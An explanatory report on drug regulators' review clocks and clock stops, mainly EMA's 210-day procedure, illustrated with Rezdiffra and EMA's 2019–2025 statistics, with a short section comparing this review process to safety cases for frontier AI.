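# Clock stops and review deadlines in drug regulation, and what they would mean for frontier AI safety cases

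## What is a review clock, and what can stop it?

A review clock is the count of days a drug regulator has used toward its deadline for assessing a new medicine. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, has 210 days for a standard review and stops counting while the company answers questions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps counting, but it can refuse to start a review, move its deadline, or close one review and open another. A regulator can therefore meet its deadline even when the decision on a medicine takes far longer than the set number of days.

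Rezdiffra (resmetirom) is an example. It treats liver scarring in people with MASH, a disease in which fat collects in the liver and inflames it, and which can lead to cirrhosis and cancer. The EU had no authorised treatment for MASH before it, according to EMA's *First treatment against liver scarring*. The manufacturer, Madrigal Pharmaceuticals, applied on 12 February 2024. The authorisation came on 18 August 2025, the date in EMA's *Rezdiffra (resmetirom)* (2025), which is 553 days later. Yet the review used only about 210 days of EMA's clock. The dates in EMA's *Assessment report Rezdiffra* (2025) account for most of the difference:

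| Period | Days | What happened | On EMA's clock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Feb to 29 Feb 2024 | 17 | EMA checked that the application was complete | No |
| 29 Feb to 27 June 2024 | 119 | EMA's experts reviewed it and agreed a list of questions | Yes |
| 27 June 2024 to 24 Jan 2025 | 211 | Madrigal prepared its answers | No |
| 24 Jan to 27 Mar 2025 | 62 | The experts assessed the answers and agreed a second list | Yes |
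| 27 Mar to 20 May 2025 | 54 | Madrigal prepared its answers | No |
| 20 May to 19 June 2025 | 30 | The experts finished and gave a favourable opinion | Yes |
| 19 June to 18 Aug 2025 | 60 | The European Commission took the final decision | No |

The rows on the clock add up to 211 days, within a day or two depending on how one counts the first and last days of each period. EMA's experts spent about 210 days on the application, while everyone else waited 553 days for the result.

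### Who applies, who reviews and who decides

The company that wants to sell a medicine, called the applicant, submits a dossier. This file contains administrative information, data on the drug's manufacturing and quality control, and results from laboratory studies, animal studies and trials in people. For Rezdiffra, the evidence from patients came from one main trial, and Madrigal submitted an interim analysis of it after a year of treatment.

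In Europe, EMA's expert committee, the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), assesses the evidence in a medicine's dossier and adopts an opinion. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then "ultimately decides" whether companies may market the medicine across the Union, according to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*. The 210 days cover the committee's work and end with its opinion.

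The FDA does both jobs in the United States. It approved Rezdiffra on 14 March 2024 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *FDA approves West Conshohocken firm's drug for liver disease*, 2024), two weeks after EMA's clock had started and 17 months before the European authorisation. The gap is a poor measure of which agency works faster, because a company chooses when to apply to each.

### Active, applicant and elapsed time

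This report distinguishes active time, the days that count against the regulator's deadline, from applicant time, the days the applicant spends answering questions or repairing its application, and elapsed time, all the calendar days from first submission to final decision. For Rezdiffra, active time was about 211 days, applicant time about 265 and elapsed time about 553. The other 77 days went to the completeness check and the Commission's decision, which count as neither active nor applicant time.

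According to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, an assessment takes up to 210 "active" days, with one or two interruptions, and usually lasts around a year in total. The first interruption usually takes three months and the second one month. For Rezdiffra, Madrigal took seven months for the first and almost two for the second. EMA's *Key achievements in 2025* gives the average clock-stop duration in 2025 as 159 days, so Rezdiffra's clock was stopped for longer than average.

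Clock stops vary widely in length. For 2012, EMA published the active and stopped days for every medicine on which the CHMP gave an opinion. Enurev Breezhaler, an inhaled drug for chronic lung disease, had 183 active days and no stopped days. Eylea, for an eye disease, had 210 active days and 246 stopped days. NexoBrid, which removes dead tissue from burns, also had 210 active days but 463 stopped days, so its review took about seven months longer than Eylea's. The active time alone doesn't show this difference. Veterinary reviews can also have long stops. EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* lists a bird flu vaccine for chicks with 209 active days and 491 stopped days.

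Applicant time can also include delay that the applicant didn't cause. A company may be slow, or it may have filed too early, but the regulator writes the questions, and a hard one can take even a diligent company months to answer. The figures show only who had the next move, so they can't be used to assign fault for the wait.

### Four ways to separate the clock from the calendar

Regulators have four ways to let a review take longer without missing its deadline. To compare them, suppose that a regulator has a deadline of 200 days and needs all 200 to read a dossier. The dossier lacks a study that the company needs 100 days to finish, and the regulator can do nothing useful in the meantime. The decision then comes on day 300 whatever the rules are, and the rules determine only how the extra 100 days are counted.

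One option is to start the clock late. Before full review, the regulator checks whether the application is complete enough to assess. EMA calls this step validation, and the FDA calls its version a filing review. The FDA can then issue a refuse-to-file letter, a notice that the application is too incomplete to review. In the invented case, the regulator spots the gap at once and sends the application back. The company finishes the study, the clock starts on day 100, and the official review lasts 200 days.

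EMA's main device is the clock stop, which pauses the clock once it is running. The applicant proposes how long it needs, and the CHMP has to agree. For example, the regulator might read for 120 days, stop the clock for 100 and read for another 80. The official review still lasts 200 days.

The FDA has no such pause, but it can extend the deadline. It commits to act on an application by a goal date, which it can push back when the company sends a major amendment, meaning substantial new material in the middle of a review. The clock runs throughout, so the official review in the invented case lasts 300 days, and the extended deadline is also 300 days. Active time is hard to compare between Europe and the US because the European figure leaves out most of the waiting, while the American one can include it.

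The last method is to end one count and start another. The FDA can end a review cycle by sending a complete response letter, in which it tells the company that it will not approve the application in its present form. If the company resubmits, a new cycle starts with a new deadline. In the invented case, the first cycle takes 120 days and the second takes 80, both well within their deadlines, and the 100 days between them count toward neither.

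The FDA used an earlier form of this device in 1960, when it had 60 days to review a new drug. That year the American firm Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, kept asking for more evidence. Each request could reset the clock, and several did, according to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). The drug turned out to cause severe limb defects in thousands of children in Europe and Canada.

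### Why regulators have deadlines

Kelsey's caution made the FDA's reputation and also shaped the agency's incentives. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre for years, and the historian Suzanne Junod describe this in *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, the agency's own account of the period. They write that after thalidomide it became a truism that the FDA earned credit only for caution and took a risk only when it approved a drug that later proved unsafe. Patients who went without a good drug were much harder to see.

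In the 1970s and 1980s, critics complained of a "drug lag", meaning that new medicines reached patients in other countries first. The AIDS epidemic made the complaint urgent, and protesters carried tombstones to the FDA's headquarters.

US law already gave the FDA a deadline of 180 days to review most applications. By 1992 the average review took more than three times as long, according to BIO (2026), the trade association of the biotechnology industry. BIO has an obvious interest in describing reviews as slow, but FDA insiders agree that they were slow and getting slower. A review division could take years to get to an application, and might then set it aside while another group finished its part.

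Companies added to the delays by submitting applications early, knowing that nobody would read them soon, and completing them while they waited. Some left blank pages for the results of unfinished studies. A former deputy in the drug centre told Woodcock and Junod, "We accepted half-baked NDAs that evolved" (an NDA, or new drug application, is the American dossier). Officials joked that companies did their drug development on the review clock. An application that arrived incomplete could easily take six or seven years.

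So a statutory time limit was not enough without the staff to meet it. The obvious remedy was more money, but for decades neither the FDA nor the industry wanted it to come from the industry. The FDA feared that it would depend, or appear to depend, on the companies it regulated. The industry called a 1985 proposal for fees a "tax on innovation". Its position shifted when the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association set two conditions for fees. They had to come on top of public funding, and the FDA could spend them only on reviewing drugs and biological products. Companies had a reason to accept fees on these terms, because reviews took so long and cost so much that approval even one month sooner would save a firm more than the fee.

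Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees and the FDA commits to review times in return. The FDA first agreed to clear its backlog and to review applications within 12 months, or within six for drugs that promised a significant improvement. It could meet these goals by either approving or refusing an application, which it regarded as critical to a credible review.

Congress renews the user-fee arrangement every five years, and the current version covers fiscal years 2023 to 2027, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Performance Reports*. The worry about dependence on the fees has also persisted. By 2012 the fees supplied 52% of the funding for the FDA's human drugs programme, as the Congressional Research Service recorded in *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, and most members of Congress treated each renewal as legislation they had to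 pass.

### What happens when a deadline expires

The consequences of a missed deadline depend on the law behind it. In Kelsey's day, a drug went on sale automatically if the FDA had not responded within 60 days, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* Kelsey had no data to prove that thalidomide was dangerous, but the company had not given her convincing data that it was safe. The drug would have gone on sale by default if she had not repeatedly requested evidence. Similarly, as late as 1983, FDA officials described some medical device filings for which silence within a set period amounted to approval.

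Lawmakers can also write the opposite rule, under which the regulator's silence at the deadline counts as refusal. The product then stays off the market, but the applicant has a decision it can challenge.

A third option is that nothing happens when the deadline passes. The FDA overran the 180-day limit in US law for years, and the drugs stayed in the queue. A regulator that misses such a deadline may face bad publicity or a difficult budget hearing, but the product's legal status does not change.

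In both the EU and the United States, a company may not market a new drug until it is approved, with narrow exceptions such as access for seriously ill patients who have no alternative. This rule determines who bears the burden of a stopped clock. While EMA waited 265 days for Madrigal's answers, the company earned nothing from Rezdiffra in Europe. Patients there went without an authorised treatment, but they were not exposed to a marketed drug that EMA had not finished assessing.

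### Safety cases for AI

A safety case is a document in which a developer argues, step by step and with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular setting. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes them for the most capable general-purpose AI systems, with the developer writing the case before a major decision such as whether to release a model.

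A safety case resembles a drug dossier closely enough to make the comparison worth trying. In both, the developer produces most of the evidence and has to persuade a sceptical reader, since a safety case assumes that the system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. That reader may be a regulator, which may also make the decision. The regulator will find gaps and ask questions, and somebody will have to decide whether the days spent answering them count towards the deadline. Buhl and colleagues also say that developers and regulators still have to build the capacity to review safety cases, which is roughly the problem the FDA had before 1992.

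The comparison between drug and AI reviews is weakest on what happens during the wait. The law already keeps a medicine off the market while the clock is stopped, but an AI model stays unreleased during a review only if a rule or the developer's own promise requires it.

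## How does the European 210-day review work?

EMA splits its 210 days into three rounds of assessment, lasting 120, 60 and 30 days. The first round ends with a list of questions for the company, and the second usually does too. The clock stops after each list. The third round ends with the CHMP's opinion.

EMA's *European Medicines Agency pre-authorisation procedural advice for users of the centralised procedure* (2026) gives the day-by-day timetable for the EU-wide route to market. Seven months before a company plans to apply, EMA begins to appoint the people who will lead the review. Once EMA has validated the application, the review starts on the next monthly start date, so a company that just misses one can lose several weeks that aren't counted on any clock.

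### Days 1 to 120: two separate assessments

Two members of the CHMP, the rapporteur and the co-rapporteur, lead the review. Each has a team of assessors, and the two teams write their reports independently, according to EMA. If one team overlooks a problem, the other may still find it.

Both reports are due around day 80. EMA then sends them to the company for information only, because the rapporteurs' conclusions are preliminary and the rest of the committee may disagree. The company therefore sees many of the likely questions about 40 days before the clock stops. It can start on its answers while the days still count as EMA's time, so applicant time understates how long companies work on them.

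Late reports shorten this head start. In EMA's *Overview of comments received on guidance on time allowed for applicants* (2008), industry commenters complained that the day-80 reports sometimes came late and asked that companies be free to enquire about overdue ones. EMA rejected the comment because it considered its guidance on response times the wrong place for rules about such contacts. Companies should still not approach the rapporteurs before day 120 to help the review along, although the rapporteurs may approach them.

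Meanwhile, EMA's drug safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), reviews the company's plan for managing the medicine's risks once it is on sale. A PRAC member reports on the plan by day 94, and PRAC and CHMP members comment by day 100. On day 112 the rapporteurs discuss the draft questions with peer reviewers, who are CHMP members assigned to look for weak reasoning and for disagreements between the two teams.

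The CHMP adopts the final list of questions on day 120, and the clock stops. If the committee wants inspectors to visit a factory or trial site, it must ask by the same day.

### Days 121 to 210: answers, remaining issues and an opinion

The clock restarts at day 121 when the company sends its answers. The two teams now produce a joint report by day 157. PRAC discusses the risk plan again on day 166, and the results of any inspection are due by day 180. On that day the CHMP decides whether anything remains unresolved. Usually something does, so the CHMP adopts a second list, called the list of outstanding issues, and stops the clock again.

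Day 181 begins when the company sends its second set of answers or attends an oral explanation, which is a hearing before the CHMP. Either side can ask for a hearing, and EMA usually organises one when the committee still has major objections. The rapporteurs may also suggest consulting outside specialists, doctors or patients, for example about how a medicine would work in everyday practice.

The rapporteurs have about two weeks to assess the final answers, because their joint report is due on day 195. The CHMP then adopts its opinion by day 210. It normally decides by consensus. If it can't, the majority view becomes the opinion, and EMA publishes the dissenting views with the assessment report.

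Each round is half as long as the one before. This suits a review in which fewer questions remain open as it proceeds, but it leaves assessors little time for unexpected evidence near the end. If a large new study arrived on day 181, they would have to read it in a fraction of the time they had for the original studies.

### From the opinion to the decision

The European Commission's decision comes up to 67 days after the opinion, the sum of four legal limits. EMA has 15 days to send the opinion to the Commission, which has 15 days to draft a decision. Member States then have 22 days to comment, and the Commission has another 15 to finish the decision.

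Translation takes up most of the first 30 days. The company must supply the product information in all EU languages, plus Icelandic and Norwegian, within five days of the opinion, and national authorities then check the wording. If a Member State raises an important new scientific question at this stage that EMA's opinion did not address, the procedure stops and the application returns to EMA.

A company that disagrees with the opinion can ask for a re-examination. It must give notice within 15 days of receiving the opinion and explain its grounds within 60 days of that same date. EMA appoints new rapporteurs, and the CHMP has up to 60 active days to reach a final opinion. If the company uses all its time, the re-examination adds about 120 days, half of which is the company's own time.

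The CHMP reconsiders only the points the company raises, using only the scientific data it had when it adopted the first opinion. A re-examination can therefore help a company that thinks the committee misread a trial, but not one whose trial was too small. A company can sometimes contest a favourable opinion too, for instance if it gave up part of its application to meet the committee's objections but still believes it was right.

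### The legal power to stop the clock

The legal basis for the review is Regulation (EC) No 726/2004. Article 6(3) requires EMA to ensure that the CHMP gives its opinion within 210 days of receiving a valid application. The completeness check doesn't count towards the 210 days because the period starts only once EMA has a valid application. The same article requires the analysis of the scientific data to last at least 80 days, unless both rapporteurs declare that they have finished sooner.

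The clock stop comes from Article 7(c) of the Regulation (consolidated text, EUR-Lex 2022). The CHMP may ask a company to supplement its application "within a specific time period". If it does, the 210-day limit "shall be suspended" until the company provides the information. The limit is also suspended for the time the company is allowed to prepare oral or written explanations.

The Regulation doesn't limit the length or number of clock stops. The CHMP must set a period for the answers, but it chooses how long that period is. The suspension is also automatic, regardless of whether the company or the regulator caused the problem, or whether the assessors could have continued with another part of the dossier.

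In principle, a committee that was running late could stop its own clock by asking an unnecessary question. The fixed timetable makes this harder, because the committee asks its questions at the same two points in every standard review. If it hasn't finished reading by day 120, it still has to produce its list of questions, and it has only one more planned chance to ask for anything else.

Article 8(2) requires inspectors to visit a manufacturing site within the 210-day limit. But days when the clock is stopped don't count towards those 210, so an inspection can take much longer than the limit suggests if the clock is stopped for part of it.

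### How long a company may take to answer

The CHMP fills the gap in the Regulation with a policy of its own. EMA's *Time allowed for applicants to respond to questions and issues* (2009) contains the version that took effect in January 2009, three years after the first one. Its limits are as follows:

| Clock stop | Standard time | Possible extension | Condition for the extension |
|---|---|---|---|
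| After the day-120 questions | 3 months | Up to 3 months | A scientific justification that the CHMP accepts |
| After the day-180 issues | 1 month | 1 month | Exceptional circumstances and a scientific justification |
| Any further stop | None | Case by case | An inspection that the CHMP has ordered, or a need for outside experts |

To get more time for the first answers, the company writes to the chair of the CHMP, and the committee considers the request at its next full meeting. It agrees only if it thinks the extra time will let the company answer in full. It would not normally let the first stop last more than six months. An oral explanation can lengthen the second stop, since the CHMP normally schedules the hearing a month after the written answers.

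The CHMP adopted this version because extensions had become too easy to get and, in its experience, routine ones sometimes added nothing to the review. EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, opposed the change. It argued that companies sometimes need longer to write good answers, and that good answers speed up the rest of the review. A company that ran out of time would have to apply again, which would duplicate work on both sides.

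EFPIA was right that filing a new application to gain three months is wasteful, since it starts another 210-day clock. But companies have little reason to prepare in advance when everyone expects the limit to be doubled. The CHMP responded by keeping the extensions and examining the reasons for them more closely.

The industry also wanted the CHMP to accept practical reasons. A small company has few staff, a large one may receive questions from several regulators in the same month, and partners in a joint venture all have to contribute to the answers. The CHMP refused to drop the word "scientific" from its conditions. It replied that companies could mention other reasons, but that it might not take them into account.

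Under this policy, a company can get more time if a question is hard, but it can't count on getting more time if its staff are busy. These reasons are hard to separate in practice. The industry gave the example of a question that forces a company to recode the records of every patient in a trial. The reason for the work is scientific, but how long it takes depends on how many people the company assigns to it.

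EMA still refers companies to the CHMP's clock-stop rules in its 2026 advice, and warns them that the committee agrees to extensions "only exceptionally".

### New studies during a clock stop

A clock stop gives companies a reason to apply too early. A company could file before its last trial has finished, wait for the questions, and complete the trial while the clock is stopped, much as American companies used the FDA's queue before 1992. The CHMP calls such applications "premature", and preventing them is one of the three aims of its policy, along with giving companies enough time to answer and keeping the procedure efficient.

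The main safeguard is that a company generally should not use its answers to introduce substantial data from new studies unless the CHMP asked for them. It may send new analyses, such as longer follow-up of patients in a study already in the dossier.

A company that applies with one-year results from a trial can add the two-year results if they arrive during the first clock stop. It should leave out results from a different trial that finishes during the stop, unless the committee has asked for them. This restriction matters most after day 180, when the assessors have only 30 days left and will accept very little data from new studies.

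Industry commenters objected that new data don't always mean the application was premature. A dossier can be complete when the company files it, and a useful study may still finish during the review. EMA replied that its guidance made no such assumption, but it kept the rule. Assessors may therefore sometimes reach an opinion without a relevant study that already exists, but they don't have to start again on a dossier that keeps changing.

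The rule also has a gap, because the CHMP can ask for results from additional studies. A company that knows its dossier lacks an important trial can guess that the committee will ask for it. If it does, the company gets up to six months to finish the trial, with the committee's permission.

Meetings before submission are meant to catch these cases. Companies discuss their ongoing studies with EMA and the rapporteurs, who can say that an application looks premature or would benefit from waiting for more data. But the company decides when to file and can ignore the advice. Industry commenters complained that the meetings come too late to help, usually six or seven months before submission, when the dossier is nearly finished. They preferred a discussion 18 to 24 months ahead. EMA acknowledged the point but said it was not relevant to guidance on response times.

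### A calendar example

Suppose EMA starts the clock for a hypothetical medicine on 1 January 2027. The company uses all the time it is allowed, the CHMP uses all 210 days, and the Commission uses all 67. The table shows the timeline with the standard clock stops of 91 and 30 days, and again with both extensions granted, which lengthens the stops to 183 and 61 days.

| Step | Day on the timetable | Standard stops | Both extensions |
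|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | 1 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027 |
| CHMP adopts its questions and the clock stops | 120 | 30 Apr 2027 | 30 Apr 2027 |
| Company answers and the clock restarts | 121 | 31 Jul 2027 | 31 Oct 2027 |
| CHMP lists outstanding issues and the clock stops | 180 | 28 Sep 2027 | 29 Dec 2027 |
| Company answers and the clock restarts | 181 | 29 Oct 2027 | 29 Feb 2028 |
| CHMP adopts its opinion | 210 | 27 Nov 2027 | 29 Mar 2028 |
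| Commission takes its decision | 277 | 2 Feb 2028 | 4 Jun 2028 |

The first review takes 398 days and the second 521. Both use 210 days of EMA's clock, so the extensions delay the decision by four months without changing the official review time. With standard stops, the applicant takes 121 days, or 30% of the total. With both extensions, the applicant takes 244 days, or 47% of the total, which is longer than the CHMP spends on the assessment.

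Validation comes on top of these totals. Rezdiffra, the liver drug, took 536 days after validation, slightly longer than the example with both extensions.

In practice, reviews also have to fit the committees' meeting dates, so answering a week early may not bring the decision forward by a week. The CHMP can give a favourable opinion before day 210 if the company's first answers settle everything, because it then doesn't need a second list or a second clock stop.

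### The accelerated route

A company can ask for accelerated assessment under Article 14(9) of the Regulation if its product is of major interest for public health, particularly as a therapeutic innovation. If the CHMP agrees, the review limit falls from 210 days to 150.

Major public health interest has no fixed definition, so the company has to argue its case, ideally in five to ten pages, by describing the unmet need and how the medicine would address it. It should send the request at least two or three months before it applies. The CHMP decides after hearing from the rapporteurs and publishes the outcome. Agreeing to a faster review doesn't commit the CHMP to a favourable opinion, and the company has to meet the same standard of evidence as any other applicant.

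The accelerated timetable has rounds of 90, 30 and 30 days. By default, the clock stops for one month while the company answers the first list of questions, and does not stop after the second. Advanced therapies, such as gene and cell therapies, have two rounds, of 120 and 30 days, because more committees take part in their review.

With a one-month stop and 67 days for the Commission, an accelerated review takes about 247 days from the start of the clock to the decision, 151 fewer than the 398 in the standard example. Only 60 of those 151 days come from the shorter review clock. The other 91 come from giving the company 30 days to answer instead of 121.

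The faster route therefore depends heavily on the company being ready. EMA tells applicants that the dossier must be mature and contain all the relevant data when they file, and that this matters even more for a 150-day review than for a standard one. It also asks them to describe their factories and main trials in advance so it can arrange any inspections early. If an inspection still doesn't fit, EMA may have to change the timetable.

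### The cut from 210 days to 180

A new EU law will shorten the standard review to 180 days. Negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed on it in December 2025, and the Parliament gave final approval on 25 November 2026, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). The EU published it on 3 December as Regulation (EU) 2026/2648, together with a new directive.

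The EU's new pharmaceutical legislation enters into force on 23 December 2026 (RAPS, *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month*, 2026), but most of its provisions apply only from December 2028. In the meantime, EMA has to rewrite its guidance and adapt its procedures and computer systems (EMA, *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*).

EMA links the shorter deadline to a simpler committee structure. Five scientific committees for human medicines will become two, the CHMP and PRAC, with support from outside experts. This should speed up applications that now pass through several committees, each of which has to read the file, discuss it and send on its comments.

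The reform keeps the clock stop almost unchanged. The final compromise text, in the Council of the EU's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), dates from February 2026. In March, the Commission's health department, DG SANTE, called the agreement's content final in its presentation *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), although legal references could still change before publication.

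Article 10 of the compromise text again suspends the time limit until the company provides the information the CHMP requested, and for the time allowed to prepare explanations. It still sets no limit on the length or number of stops. It also lets the CHMP suspend an application within 90 days of validation if the data are too poor or immature to assess.

The new law also speeds up the Commission's decision. It shortens three of the four steps after the opinion from 15 days to 12 each, which saves another nine days. The standard example would fall by about 10%, from 398 days to about 359, or fewer if Member States also get less than their present 22 days to comment. The two extensions in the other example add 123 days, roughly three times as much as the reform removes.

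A shorter clock could make the stops longer. When a result is unclear, assessors can try to work it out from the dossier, which uses active time, or ask the company, in which case the clock may stop while they wait for an answer. With 30 fewer active days, they have more reason to ask.

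## Why did European clock stops lengthen, and did stricter rules shorten them?

European clock stops grew by a third in 2022, to an average of 205 days, and fell back to 159 days by 2025. EMA credits the fall to its stricter handling of requests for extra time. That probably helped, but half the fall came too early for the stricter rules to have caused it. The causes of the rise are also uncertain.

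### The rise and fall, year by year

The table gives average days for medicines that received a favourable opinion. The figures up to 2023 come from EMA's *Annual Report 2023*, and those for 2024 come from the following year's report. Each total includes five days between the opinion and the Commission's part of the process.

| Year | Active time | Clock stops | Commission's decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
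| 2019 | 193 | 168 | 57 | 423 |
| 2020 | 196 | 162 | 56 | 419 |
| 2021 | 185 | 154 | 50 | 394 |
| 2022 | 196 | 205 | 55 | 461 |
| 2023 | 204 | 198 | 58 | 465 |
| 2024 | 196 | 182 | 51 | 434 |

In 2022 the total rose by 67 days, and longer clock stops account for 51 of them. That was the only year in the table in which the clock was stopped, on average, for longer than it ran.

In 2025 the average stop was 46 days below the peak, and the total fell to 421 days. According to EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026), the average would have been 147 days without two medicines, for which the CHMP had agreed to long stops before it began to examine requests systematically. If the average covers roughly the 104 medicines that EMA recommended that year, those two stops must have lasted about two years each.

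EMA correctly describes the fall as a 22% reduction, but measures it from the worst year. Stops averaged 161 days from 2019 to 2021, so by 2025 they had only returned to their earlier length. The 147-day figure would be the lowest in the series, but it excludes two long stops from 2025, although no other year's figure leaves any out. Other years probably had a few very long stops too, and excluding those would also lower their averages.

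Between 2024 and 2025 the average clock stop fell by 23 days, but the average total review time fell by only 13 because the other stages together took about ten days longer.

The averages also mix very different products. In 2024 the overall average fell by 16 days, but stops for medicines with a new active substance lengthened from 179 days to 188. The whole improvement therefore came from other products, such as generics and biosimilars (close copies of existing biological medicines). EMA's separate indicator for new active substances and biosimilars combined fell from 170 days to 151 in 2025, but it had already been below the 180-day target in both previous years.

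### Why the stops grew

EMA complains mainly about premature applications, such as those based on very early interim results, according to Citeline's *EMA Says No To Extending Clock-Stops For Immature Marketing Applications*.

Companies do submit weak applications to EMA. They withdrew 18 applications in 2023 and 20 in 2025, in most cases because the data could not support an authorisation. But they withdrew only 11 in 2022, when clock stops were longest, so withdrawals are a poor guide to why stops were so long that year. EMA's average clock-stop figures also don't separate time companies spent finishing studies from time they spent answering ordinary questions.

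Better preparation seems to go with shorter stops. Companies can ask EMA for scientific advice on study design while they are developing a medicine. In 2024 the clock stopped for an average of 160 days for medicines with such advice, compared with 182 days for all medicines, and the gap was slightly larger in 2023. But companies that seek advice may be better organised, so the advice itself may not shorten the stops.

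Companies also often miss the submission dates they give EMA. EMA's *H2-25 MAAs pipeline monitoring exercise* (2026) tracked the applications companies planned to file in the second half of 2025. About 57% arrived on time, up from 48% in the same period of 2023. Another 8% arrived late but within the year, and companies postponed or dropped the rest. Companies gave an average of 51 days' notice of a first delay, and in one case three days. Their reasons included unfinished trials, manufacturing problems, a wish to align with FDA requirements and staff shortages.

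Late filings are a weak explanation for longer clock stops. EMA says they disrupt assessors' workloads, but assessors do most of their work while the clock is running. A company that postpones may even be doing what EMA wants by waiting until its dossier is ready. At most, late filings could lengthen clock stops indirectly, if overloaded assessors send companies questions that the assessors could have settled themselves with more time.

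Inspections are another possible cause, since they can justify an extra stop. EMA counted 96 inspections of manufacturing practice in 2022 and 209 in 2023. The low number in 2022 could reflect a pandemic backlog, because EMA and the national agencies kept their emergency working arrangements until May 2023. However, stops were shortest in 2021, when the pandemic was also disrupting travel, so a backlog could explain the longer stops only if it took a year to affect the averages.

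The last explanation is the number of questions assessors ask. EMA's Fran Day gave counts for three dossiers in a 2024 presentation to industry, *Ongoing initiatives for the CP* (the centralised procedure, the EU-wide route to market). In the table, the first number in each pair is the count of major objections, which block approval unless the company resolves them, and the second is the count of lesser concerns.

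| Dossier | Quality | Laboratory and animal studies | Trials in people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 / 90 | 2 / 14 | 6 / 67 | 10 / 171 |
| Second | 5 / 73 | 0 / 12 | 1 / 68 | 6 / 153 |
| Third | 0 / 127 | 0 / 11 | 3 / 43 | 3 / 181 |

The third dossier drew 127 concerns about quality, which covers how the company makes and tests the medicine. None was a major objection. Across the three dossiers, 96% of the points raised were lesser concerns.

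These dossiers came from a pilot that was partly meant to reduce the number of questions. Companies filled in the factual parts of the assessment report in advance, and assessors could ask them simple questions directly, such as where to find a table. Even so, each company received more than 150 points to answer. Day showed examples of clinical questions that companies and assessors could have settled before day 80. Assessors also told EMA that they often had to delete the company's pre-filled text, and that sorting through it was harder than starting from scratch.

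Three dossiers can't show whether assessors asked more questions in 2022 than before, but they do show that the regulator creates some of the applicant's work. EMA seems to accept this. Its *Mid-year report 2025* (2025) describes an effort to change the culture so that assessors ask the key questions and leave out the "nice-to-haves". EMA has since written workbooks for assessors and held workshops on the subject.

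### How EMA tightened the rules

In October 2023 the CHMP looked at the trend in extensions and decided to appoint a working group to find ways to minimise them. The group, called GIREX (Group for Internal Rules for Extensions of clock-stops), drew its members from EMA's main committees.

The first change came on 1 April 2024, when EMA began requiring a standard template for every extension request. The company had to justify the extra time and declare whether the reason was new or already known. This declaration helps identify premature applications, because a company that knew of the problem when it filed could have waited.

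In July 2024 the CHMP agreed to apply its 2009 policy on response times strictly again. It also began discussing extension requests in its full meetings. EMA monitored requests much more closely from September and has complete records from that month on. It then revived the working group as GIREX II, which examines each request before the meeting. Part of the group's job is to make sure the CHMP and the Committee for Advanced Therapies, which assesses gene and cell therapies, treat similar requests alike.

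EMA's reform mainly required the CHMP to follow its existing policy, which it had become lax in applying, and set no new limit.

Day also presented the available figures on requests:

| Period | After day 120 | After day 180 | Total | Length requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, incomplete | 9 | 13 | 22 | 9 under six months, 10 for six to twelve, 3 over twelve |
| 2023, incomplete | 4 | 19 | 23 | 11 under six months, 9 for six to twelve, 3 over twelve |
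| 1 September to 15 November 2024 | 13 | 15 | 28 | On average, 4.1 extra months after day 120 and 2 after day 180 |

EMA recorded more requests in eleven weeks of 2024 than in either of the two full years, but companies may not have been asking more often. Day warned that the earlier counts probably cover only a fraction of the requests, and EMA's *Highlight report* (2024) on the same meeting confirms that nobody tracked them systematically until mid-2024. EMA therefore doesn't know how many extensions companies sought when the stops were longest.

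At the 2024 rate, EMA would receive about 130 requests for more time a year, compared with the 121 applications it received that year. Asking for more time had become a normal part of a review. The policy allows up to three extra months after the first list of questions and one after the second. On average, companies asked for more than that in both cases, even though the CHMP had already decided to be strict.

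The longest requests best fit EMA's complaint that companies apply too early. A company may need several months to answer 150 questions, but one that asks for more than a year may well still be finishing a study.

### Did enforcement cause the fall?

The best evidence that stricter rules shortened clock stops comes from the companies whose requests for more time the CHMP refused. *EMA’s Tougher Stance On Substandard Filings Shows Early Success*, a trade-press article in Pink Sheet on the first results, reported that none of these companies withdrew and that they answered within the agreed time. If so, some companies had been asking for time they didn't need. *EMA Slashes Average Clock-Stop Extensions By 18% To Speed Up Drug Reviews* (Sharma, 2025) reported further progress that October.

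However, a company that hurries to answer on time might leave gaps that the assessors have to raise again in the second round, or that count against the company in the opinion.

The timing is a bigger problem for EMA's account. The average stop fell by 23 days between 2022 and 2024, and by another 23 in 2025. A medicine that took the average 434 days and was authorised on the last day of 2024 would have begun its review in October 2023 and reached day 120 in February 2024, before EMA introduced the template. Most medicines authorised in 2024 would have begun their first and longest stop even earlier. The new rules could have shortened some second stops that year, but they can't explain much of the first 23-day fall.

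The second 23 days are more plausible. A medicine authorised in mid-2025 after an average review would have received its first questions around September 2024, just as the close monitoring began. Roughly half of the medicines authorised in 2025 would have received theirs earlier, including Rezdiffra, whose first stop began days before the CHMP returned to the strict policy. The 2025 average therefore only partly reflects the new regime, and the 2026 figures will be a better test.

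Stops might also have shortened without any reform. The 2022 average was far above those of the three preceding years, and unusually high figures tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. EMA also changed several other things at about the same time, including its pre-application meetings with companies and its guidance to assessors on questions. Without a control group of similar applications under the old rules, the averages can't separate these effects.

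The averages may also leave out the applications that the rules affected most, because EMA's charts cover only medicines with a favourable opinion. Suppose a company needs a year to finish a trial. Lax rules let it stop the clock for that year, and its approval then raises the average. If strict rules lead it to withdraw, finish the trial and reapply with a complete dossier, the average falls even though patients wait at least as long.

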